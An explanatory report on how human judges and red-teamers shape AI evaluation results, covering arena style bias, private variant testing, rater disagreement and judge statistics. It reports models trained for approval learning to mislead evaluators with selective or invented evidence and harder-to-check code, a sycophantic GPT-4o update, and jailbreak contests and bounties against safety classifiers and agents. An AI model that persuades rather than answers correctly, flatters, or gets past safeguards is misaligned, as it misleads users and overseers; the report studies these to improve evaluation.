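LMArena, the largest arena, introduced its own adjustment in August 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. When they controlled for length and formatting, the rankings changed. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds. The site, now called Arena, acknowledges as a limitation that positive answers may also tend to be better.

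Adjusting for formatting raises the same doubt, because clear headings can make an answer more useful, and removing their effect may remove real quality along with the bias. The French study tested this by comparing its rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with all seven than the raw ranking did, although every difference could be due to chance. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest of the seven, was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.70 for the adjusted one. The comparison didn't include GPT-5.3, so it can't confirm that model's leap to first place, though the leap may look more plausible. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

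An experiment can get closer to the cause by changing the answers themselves. In *Style Over Substance*, crowdworkers and experts compared machine-generated answers that were deliberately flawed. They rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score fluent answers with factual errors above accurate answers that are short or ungrammatical.

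### Versions chosen for the arena

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, optimised for conversation, in LMArena. Its long, chatty answers took it to second place. When LMArena added the version that people could download, that version came 32nd. The second-place ranking reflected what voters liked, but the public couldn't get the model that earned it.

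*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the arena's rules made such mismatches possible. Selected companies could test many versions privately and did not have to publish them all, and nothing guaranteed that the listed version matched the one on sale. The paper names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. Several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models in the arena, so they had both inside knowledge and an interest in the outcome.

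Private testing can raise a score even without training. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and the standard error of each score is 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 15 points too high through luck alone. If the versions also differ in style, the company will tend to pick the one that best suits the arena's voters. Scoring the chosen version again with new votes from the arena would remove the boost from luck but not the advantage of suiting its voters' taste.

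Companies can also train on the votes and conversations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 61.4% of the arena's data went to companies that keep their models closed, and estimates that training on such data can improve a model's rank significantly. Some of that improvement may be real, since a model trained on people's actual questions may answer them better. Testing the model in a second arena with different voters would help show how much of the improvement carries over.

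### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether training models for human approval makes people worse at judging their output. They used small models that are now very old. One answered two-option questions about a long story and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. Both tasks had a known answer, so the researchers could compare the judges' approval with correctness.

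The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different rewards. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers rewarded the programming model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people who checked programs in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests each on average. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, about 34 per problem.

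The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge answers from before and after training. The evaluators did not know which answers were which.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
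| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved. With the first reward, evaluators made more errors than if they had guessed at random. The trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people look for.

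The evaluators had a financial reason to be accurate, since they earned $3 for a correct judgment about a story and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They had the story in front of them, but it was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and they had only three minutes. They had ten minutes for each program. People with more time might have caught many of the mistakes, as did the people who set the correct answers, who had no time limit.

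Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later inspected the code and found serious problems with the training. The reward models didn't receive the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. The question-answering model received only the beginning of each story, and they estimated that about 86% to 88% of these shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, the model could learn to be persuasive but not to answer correctly.

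The critics reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using the newer Llama 3.1, full stories and a prompt that let the model reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original setup. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from giving the model the full stories.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, and that Wen and colleagues' paper does not mention the restriction. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these models still stands. But it is weak evidence that ordinary training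 has the same effect. Together, the two studies suggest that training for approval improves accuracy when whoever gives the reward can check the answer, and may improve only persuasiveness when they can't.

The critics accept that the danger is real and mention that it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In a trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' judgment, so it had in effect relied on the same kind of judge both to train the model and to approve it.

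### Experts who had the wrong answer

Even expert judges with plenty of time can be wrong when a model knows more than they do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. Every problem had a numerical answer that was hard to guess, and a program compared the model's answer with the expert's.

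GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own code, at first seemed to have failed several problems. When the researchers went back to the experts, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After they corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems all turned out to be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. If, for example, three of the experts' solutions had been wrong and nobody had noticed, Astra would have scored 46, and the experts' mistakes would have looked like limits of the model.

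The researchers found these mistakes by rechecking the answers where the model and the expert disagreed. They would have missed an error that both had made. Two people working separately are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance, but some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems, so a shared error is possible.

The experts accepted the calculation even though it showed they were wrong. A model can therefore score higher than the people who wrote the answers. This works only for physics problems with numerical answers. Chandra and colleagues add that, in their experience, current agents still have poor taste in choosing problems, though they say they can't quantify this.

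### Why agreement with experts has a ceiling

Taste in research is much harder to test because nobody can check it by calculation. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. They used experts' opinions as the correct answers because they had no better standard.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, four to each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart while being strongly confident about both. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer.

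Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time. A stricter method gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched these answers 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than guessing.

The human figure depends heavily on how the researchers selected the pairs. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, which is close to chance. Recordings of the discussions show that in 17% of cases, they disagreed because one person had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Talking may not resolve those two kinds of disagreement, and no existing answer key could resolve them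 either.

This kind of score measures how closely a model matches the experts, so every disagreement with them counts as a mistake. Suppose the experts compare 100 pairs of proposals. On 20 pairs, they all share a false assumption and prefer the worse proposal. On the other 80, each expert is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent.

A second expert would agree with the first on all 20 of the misleading pairs and on about 60 of the others, for a score of 80%. A model that always chose the better proposal would score lower, at 68%, because it would disagree with the first expert on all 20 misleading pairs and agree on 68 of the others.

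A model that scored above 77% would predict these researchers' preferences better than their colleagues do, which could be useful in itself. But the score wouldn't show whether the model had better judgment or had learned the group's shared tastes, including the mistaken ones.

Poor taste also doesn't fully explain Fable 5's lower score. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did so anyway. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points.

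Sometimes the whole task is to match people's opinions. *TasteBench* (2026) asked models to predict which of two foods a panel of untrained tasters would like more. The typical taster agreed with the average of the others on 65.0% of pairs, and the best model agreed on 66.1% of the same pairs. The model could beat an individual because an average over many people is steadier than one person's opinion. The paper put the practical ceiling at about 82.5%, based on how well two halves of the panel agreed. There is no more correct answer above that ceiling for a model to find, because its task is to predict what the panel likes.

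### Results that no judge decides

Some tests of research taste score the results of a participant's choices instead of asking judges to rate the choices. In *TasteVal* (2026), people and models choose experiments on AI research tasks, and the same coding model runs them for everyone with the same computing budget and time limit. At least two specialists attempted each task after paid preparation, and the best human attempt became the standard. A model can beat that standard by choosing an experiment that the specialists would have rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 beat it overall, using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. Such tests need tasks with a measurable result, which the proposals in *TASTE* lack.

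Computer-checked proofs go furthest in removing the human judge. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Confident prose and tidy headings don't affect the result, and the check doesn't require understanding the idea behind the proof. AI agents have solved major open problems with proofs of this kind, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their work could be checked even though no expert had a solution to compare it with.

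However, an automatic check catches only the errors it tests for. Wen and colleagues' experiment also rewarded programs automatically, but it used two easy tests that many faulty programs could pass. A proof checker covers every step, so a flawed argument can't pass in the same way. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a correct proof of the wrong statement will also pass.

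## How attackers and raters determine what red-teaming finds

No program can test a chatbot on every request people might make, so developers and governments recruit people to look for failures. The results depend on the attackers, who determine which failures are found, and the raters, who decide which responses count as failures. A low attack success rate can mean that the model is safe, the attackers were weak, or the raters were lenient.

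### What attackers look for

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared the topics of three red-teaming exercises with those of conversations ordinary users had reported for bad model behavior. The exercises were Ganguli and colleagues' study, an event at the hacker convention DEF CON, and Google DeepMind's own test of the STAR method. The researchers sampled between 3,100 and 4,000 conversations from each source and sorted them into 20 topics, five of which appear here.

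| Topic | Ganguli and colleagues | DEF CON | STAR | Users' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | 12% | under 1% | 3% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

The last two topics made up 44% of the users' reports but less than 1% of the red teams' conversations. Some of that gap is reasonable, because a red team may care more about rare, serious harm than about a bad recommendation. STAR's attackers also couldn't upload documents, which some real users can do.

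The choice of recruits explains only some of the differences between the exercises. DeepMind told its attackers which rule to target and often which demographic group, so the attacks' focus on gender and race was deliberate. Ganguli and colleagues let attackers choose their own topics. None of the 38,961 attacks they collected tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had been trained on code. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that recruiting more domain experts might have produced such attacks. Their own staff, testing informally, found a type of failure that the crowdworkers had missed.

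Instructions can change the results even when the attacker stays the same. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming studies, 38 of which used human attackers. Participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and they had between half an hour and two weeks. The researchers then ran 22,500 attacks with an AI attacker and found that changing only its instructions significantly affected the success rate. Human attackers may react differently to such changes, but crowd and expert exercises usually differ in their instructions as well as their attackers.

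### How a low average can hide a capable attacker

In Ganguli and colleagues' data, attackers reported success in about 35% of attempts. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated each worker's effectiveness from an automated score for the most harmful response in each conversation. Some workers were clearly better than average and others clearly worse. After they adjusted for these differences, the models' relative safety looked much the same. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the 35% figure is now only of historical interest, but a wide spread of skill matters for any test meant to find rare failures.

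Suppose a company asks ten recruits to make 20 attempts each. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that the team finds at least one failure is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Now suppose that 2% of potential recruits succeed half the time and the rest never do. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but the team will almost certainly find nothing unless it includes a skilled recruit. The probability that it does is

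1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

A skilled recruit is nearly certain to succeed at least once in 20 attempts, so the team's chance of finding a failure is also 18%.

| Recruits | Attempts each | Team's chance if everyone is equally skilled | Team's chance if 2% have all the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 87% | 18% |
| 10 | 40 | 98% | 18% |
| 20 | 10 | 87% | 33% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% | 78% |
| 100 | 20 | almost 100% | 87% |

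If skill is rare, doubling the attempts of the same ten people uncovers few additional failures, while spreading the original 200 attempts over more people uncovers many more. Real attackers probably fall between this case and one where skill is common, and some failures take far more than two attempts to find.

If ten recruits make 200 attempts and all fail, their team might conclude with 95% confidence that the average success rate is below 1.5%. That could be true even if one potential attacker in 50 would succeed half the time. The number of recruits is more informative than the number of attempts. When all ten fail, up to about 26% of the people they were drawn from could still be skilled attackers, at the same level of confidence. That figure is too low if the people who attack the model after its release are more skilled or determined than the recruits.

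### Bounties, contests and government tests

A bounty offers money for finding a failure, which can attract people with unusual skill. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two tests of a system designed to stop a Claude model from giving dangerous scientific information. In the first, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, with a prize of up to $15,000. Success required a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and no participant found one.

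Anthropic then opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions, one per level. It counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. Four participants passed all eight levels, all in the last two days, so a five-day demonstration would have ended with no one passing all eight.

The success rate also depended on who was judging. An automated grader decided whether an entrant passed each level, which gave a rate of 4 in 339. Anthropic then reviewed the four winning entries and decided that one fully met its definition of a general method and another was borderline. If only the entry that fully met the definition counts, the rate was 1 in 339.

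The result of the first test is compatible with either rate. If one in 339 potential participants could succeed, there would be about a 58% chance that a group of 183 included nobody who could. If four in 339 could, the chance would be 11%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions and the first used a prototype that refused many harmless requests. Anthropic's chart also shows that 339 users passed the first level, so the count may leave out people who did not pass it.

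A low average success rate for attacks can conceal widespread failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study by the company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models for a share of $171,800. The models acted as agents, meaning they could use simulated tools as well as answer questions. About 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded, but every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour the organisers tested.

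The study also gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, which is the number of successes divided by user sessions instead of individual attempts. Automated judges decided first, and attackers could appeal to government experts. Attackers had a reason to appeal when a judge missed a success, but not when it wrongly credited them with one, so appeals would tend to correct only missed successes.

Success rates also depend on which participants the organisers count. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 504 registrants, 217 of them active. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one. Among all registrants, only about 15% solved the last task. But if three randomly chosen active players worked separately, the chance that at least one would solve it would be about 71%.

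Government-linked exercises have recruited both broadly and selectively. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that was open to any adult living in the country. It enrolled 457 people, who tried to make models give harmful food advice, bad travel plans or film spoilers. The organisers chose the team for a later in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. Selecting high scorers is a sensible way to find more failures, but the second team's success rate would be a poor guide to what an ordinary member of the public could do.

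### Whether specialists find more

To measure the value of expertise, researchers would have to give crowdworkers, domain experts and professional testers the same model, instructions and time. No published exercise seems to have done this with current models, and the existing evidence covers narrower comparisons.

Red-teaming sometimes requires expertise other than technical skill. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research in which most red-teamers employed by companies had limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, mention an earlier exercise in which medical professionals found serious clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

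Kim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, who often face the stereotype that they are less able. Participants tried to make a model express this prejudice by drawing on discrimination they had experienced. The study had no comparison group of people who don't face this stereotype, so it can't show that drawing on this experience made participants more successful.

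The recruitment also shows why it can be hard to involve the people a harm affects most. The researchers screened applicants for signs of trauma and excluded seven, to avoid distressing them further. Some of those excluded might have recognised harms that the participants missed.

STAR assigned half the attacks on each demographic group to members of that group and half to outsiders, and found no significant difference in success between them. Group membership made more difference when people rated the responses.

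### How raters change the failure rate

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 Americans of varied ages and ethnicities to rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They removed 19 raters for poor-quality work. An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label.

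The experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, only the experts considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the crowd did. Replacing the experts with the crowd would therefore lower the share of conversations rated unsafe by 26 percentage points, without any change to the chatbot. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying the company's policy more strictly rather than seeing more harm.

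Majority voting can hide the views of a large minority. If 40% of people consider a conversation unsafe, one randomly chosen rater would flag it 40% of the time, but a majority of a 104-person panel would do so only about 2% of the time. In the DICES data, a third of all individual ratings were "unsafe", even though the crowd's majority labelled far fewer conversations unsafe than the experts did.

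Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic characteristics influenced safety ratings more than others. People within a demographic group also disagreed, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, while white raters agreed most by how many people chose the most popular answer.

In STAR, 286 people rated 8,360 conversations. When an attacker had targeted a demographic group, members of that group said the model had broken the rule against hate speech in 50% of cases, while raters outside the group said so in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

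Only 17% of these conversations had raters from both groups, so some of the nine-point gap could come from differences between the conversations. The paper's combined figures are also unreliable. It reports the outsiders' overall rate as 30% in the text and 39% in a table, and neither can be the average of 41% and 41%.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that men rated answers to gender-related prompts 18% less toxic than women did, based on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. That figure comes from a regression on a five-point scale, so it doesn't mean that men flagged 18 percentage points fewer answers.

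Gender explained only part of the disagreement. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.38 among women and the same among men, so two panels with equal numbers of men and women could still give different results.

Differences in how safe raters find an answer can carry over into models trained on their ratings. Ali and colleagues trained one model on women's ratings and another on men's, and the first did better by 3.4 percentage points.

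Specialists can disagree just as much. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed the second half of the user's last message from health conversations and checked whether AI models recognised that information was missing. Two independent clinicians judged the same 50 answers. One accepted 52% of them and the other 70%. Four LLM judges accepted between 66% and 84%. Across all six judges, the failure rate for the same answers ranged from 16% to 48%.

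Some of the shortened messages were still answerable, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap between the clinicians. On 28 answers where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information was missing, one clinician accepted 46% and the other 68%. The sample is small, and Afrasyab both selected it and served as a third rater. The choice of LLM judge also affected the comparison between models, since a different model appeared safest when Afrasyab excluded judges from each model's own developer.

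Practitioners may underestimate these effects. Most of those interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) considered human evaluation the most trustworthy kind, but they overlooked how evaluators differ in their perspectives and biases.

### Mistakes and differences in values

Some of this disagreement is clearly error, which better raters might reduce. The 19 raters removed from DICES included people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Ganguli and colleagues doubted whether their crowdworkers knew enough to judge answers about weapons or drugs. Someone without that knowledge can be alarmed by a useless answer or fail to recognize a harmful one.

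Other disagreements come from unclear rules. STAR's raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules, and about whether a model was to blame when an attacker had tricked it. A developer could make ratings more consistent by settling both questions in the instructions, but that would be choosing a definition of harm rather than correcting a mistake.

The reasons STAR's raters gave suggest that some of their disagreement was systematic rather than random. Members of the target group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while raters outside the group more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement.

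Some differences between rater groups come from mistakes rather than different values. An outsider who misses a coded insult, for example, has made a mistake that a member of the group could correct. But if the outsider understands a flattering stereotype and considers it harmless, the two may disagree about what counts as harm. Both cases would appear in the data as a gap between groups, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences from rater error needs more work.

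STAR was designed to preserve the reasons behind raters' disagreements. When two raters differed by at least two points on a four-point scale, a third read the conversation and both explanations before giving a verdict, and the researchers kept all three ratings. They also matched raters to the question, assigning medical professionals to medical rules, fact-checkers to public information, and members of the target group to hate speech and stereotypes.

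Ali and colleagues found that training models on every individual rating, which preserves disagreement among raters, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training them on majority verdicts. This suggests that the minority ratings contained useful information, though the models may also have benefited from having more ratings.

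## How to choose judges and report their effect

Because judges differ, part of any score depends on which judges a study happened to recruit. Researchers can estimate how large that part is only if they plan for it before collecting judgments.

### How much error comes from the judges

Suppose a study collects 1,800 judgments and the AI wins half of them. If the judgments were independent, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. They aren't independent, because each person makes many of them and some people favour the AI more than others do. Some items also suit the AI better than others. If all judges do an equal share of the work, a more realistic formula is

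variance of the average = σ²_judges / J + σ²_items / I + σ²_residual / N

where J is the number of judges, I the number of items and N the total number of judgments. The first σ is the standard deviation of the judges' personal win rates, meaning the rate each would give the AI after judging a very large number of items. The second σ describes the items in the same way. The residual covers everything else, such as one judge's dislike of one particular story.

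Suppose the standard deviation is 15 points for judges, 10 for items and about 47 for the residual. Two studies each collect nine judgments on each of 200 items:

| Source of error | 9 judges, 200 judgments each | 100 judges, 18 judgments each |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 5.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Items | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Everything else | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Total standard error | 5.2 points | 2.0 points |

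The total is the square root of the summed squares. A researcher who treats the judgments as independent would report 1.2 points for both studies, but for the study with nine judges, the total is more than four times that. Giving those judges thousands of extra items would not help much, because the 5 points from the judges would remain.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of this mistake on real ratings. They simulated a model that matched human raters and a copy with 30% of its answers randomly altered, then tested whether the unaltered model was significantly better. With 5,000 ratings from the DICES safety data, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored which ratings came from the same person, and 0.045 when they accounted for this. On a set of social media comments,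 the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on some measures and to 1,000 on others. They tried only a few sample sizes, so these increases are rough.

### Generalizability theory and random effects

Generalizability theory is a standard framework for separating sources of error. It treats the judges in a study as a sample from a larger group who could have done the job, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) does with essay graders. In its simplest form, given in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the reliability of an average over J judges is

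reliability = σ²_systems / (σ²_systems + σ²_residual / J)

The first variance measures real differences between the systems, and the residual variance includes judges' reactions to particular systems. Values of at least 0.7 are usually considered adequate for decisions about groups, and values of at least 0.8 for decisions about individual cases.

*PainterBench* (2026), a drawing test for AI models, used equivalent arithmetic to decide how many people should rate each drawing. In an earlier collection, two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing correlated at 0.39. The average of eight ratings has a reliability of 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.61/8) = 0.84. Five ratings would be enough for a reliability of 0.75.

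Reliability can be low even when judges agree. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, one safety measure had a reliability of only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, which left few real differences to detect.

Which error matters also depends on the claim. A strict judge who takes a point off every system lowers all the scores without changing the ranking, whereas a judge who dislikes one system changes both. Researchers using generalizability theory therefore calculate a relative error for rankings and a larger absolute error for scores. A claim that a machine's pass rate exceeds a fixed mark requires a small absolute error.

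When judges have seen different items, researchers can estimate these quantities with a regression that has random effects for judges. The regression includes a leaning for each judge, assumes that these leanings follow a bell curve, and estimates the curve's width. It pulls the estimate for a judge with only three votes strongly towards the average, because three votes are weak evidence of anyone's taste. Petrova and colleagues used a related model for groups of voters, adjusting for age, ethnicity and politics, which let them work out whether a preference common among young Democrats had more to do with age or with party.

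Neither method lets researchers generalize a result to people unlike those in the study. Researchers who sample only psychology students can estimate how much psychology students' judgments vary, but not how retired engineers would judge.

### More items or more judgments per item

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how to divide a fixed number of judgments among items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible.

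*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the best split depends on the aim, which is probably part of the explanation. When researchers want to estimate an average score, adding a new item reduces both item error and residual error, while adding a second judgment on an old item reduces only residual error. But to learn how opinion on a single item is divided, they need many people to judge it. In either case, they should decide separately how many different people to recruit. Both studies in the table above have nine judgments per item, but one has a much larger error.

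### Reweighting the judges

Even a large group of judges can differ in makeup from the people who will use the model. Suppose 1,000 judges choose between models A and B, and 800 of them are under 40. The younger judges choose A 60% of the time and the older ones 45%, so A wins 57% of the votes. If only 40% of future users are under 40, weighting each age group by its share of users lowers A's win rate to 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45% = 51%.

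Each older voter now counts six times as much as each younger one. This reduces the result's precision to about that of 500 equally weighted voters.

Researchers can reweight only by characteristics they have measured and whose share in the target population they know. Suppose one person in ten would volunteer for this study, and in both age groups, people who wouldn't volunteer choose A ten percentage points less often than those who would. The true rate is then 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 41% = 42%, so most people prefer B. Reweighting by age can't produce this figure, because every set of age weights gives a result between 45% and 60%. Comparing eager volunteers with people who joined only after a reminder or for higher pay may suggest such a difference, but it leaves out those who never join.

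### Choosing and checking judges

When researchers compare two pools on the same items, they need at least two people from each pool per item. Otherwise they can't separate a difference between the pools from ordinary disagreement within them. Many datasets don't allow this comparison. Jha tried four and could use only two. One of the others had a single participant per conversation, and the other contained only combined scores with no judge identifiers. Publishing every judgment with an anonymous code for the judge takes almost no extra work, and most of the calculations described above depend on it.

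A known weak system, such as ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, helps identify judges who aren't trying. A second system closer in quality to the one under test would show whether attentive judges can detect smaller differences.

A qualifying test finds skilled judges better than asking people about their knowledge of AI, which did not consistently predict accuracy in those Turing tests. The test has to be long enough to exclude lucky guessers. On 20 two-option questions, about 2% of guessers will get at least 15 right. If only 2% of applicants are skilled, about half of those who pass will be guessers. A second test on new items would remove nearly all of them. The evaluation's result applies to people who can pass such a test, so researchers should report how many applicants failed.

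Practice with feedback can show whether judges performed badly because the task was new to them. If they improve on new items, they had been missing usable clues. But training doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), contributors trained for three weeks to record which details research papers report. They practised on ten papers, discussed their mistakes one-on-one and then tried five more. Even after that, their chance-corrected agreement with the lead researchers on yes-or-no questions was only 0.51.

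To separate the effect of the judges from that of the human comparators, researchers can pair each pool of judges with comparators from its own pool and from other pools, as suggested earlier for students and Prolific workers.

### When a language model can replace a judge

People don't fully agree with one another, so it's hard to know whether an LLM judge that agrees with them 70% of the time is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the model with each human judge in turn.

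At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The researcher sets one person's labels aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others, counting ties for both. If the model does at least as well as the person on 80% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 88%, the model trails by eight points. Because models are cheaper than people, the model may trail by a set margin, and the researcher tests whether the gap is significantly smaller than that margin. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of comparisons. The model passes overall if it passes this test for at least half of the people.

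Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled workers and 20 for experts. A model that trails by 15 points could therefore pass against experts but not against crowdworkers. The margin is larger for experts partly because they cost more, so passing doesn't mean that the model judges as well as they do. Across the ten datasets the researchers tried, nearly all models passed with a margin above 30 points and nearly all failed with one below 5. They warn that a researcher could make a model look good by picking weak human judges, and ask researchers to report the judges' expertise, training and agreement alongside the result.

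The original test requires the same people to label many items, which rules out much crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, the test allows the model to increase disagreement by up to 10%.

The study tested 18 models on up to 20 datasets each. With the default prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model could use its best method, the number rose to 95, though extra attempts give a model more chances to pass by luck. Results depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion.

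A model can pass against a whole pool of judges and still match part of that pool poorly. On DICES, four models passed against all raters combined, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latino raters. That group may have been a harder test because its members agreed with one another unusually well by a standard measure, which left the models less room to differ from them.

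Passing the test means little when the human judges hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect mistakes that the model and the judges share.

### What studies report about their judges

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report the number, qualifications and recruitment of human participants, the resources those people could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three leading developers with this standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details appeared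 in none. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks evaluators to describe how they trained their judges and checked the quality of the work.

Academic papers also leave out a lot. Mei and colleagues found that, of 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer AI-written texts, 23% omitted the number of judges, 29% gave no demographic information, and 65% named no recruitment platform, though some of these may not have used one. No research team had calculated in advance how large a sample it needed. Among papers that gave the number of judges, the median was three. If judges differ by 15 points, as in the example above, using three leaves an error of almost nine points.

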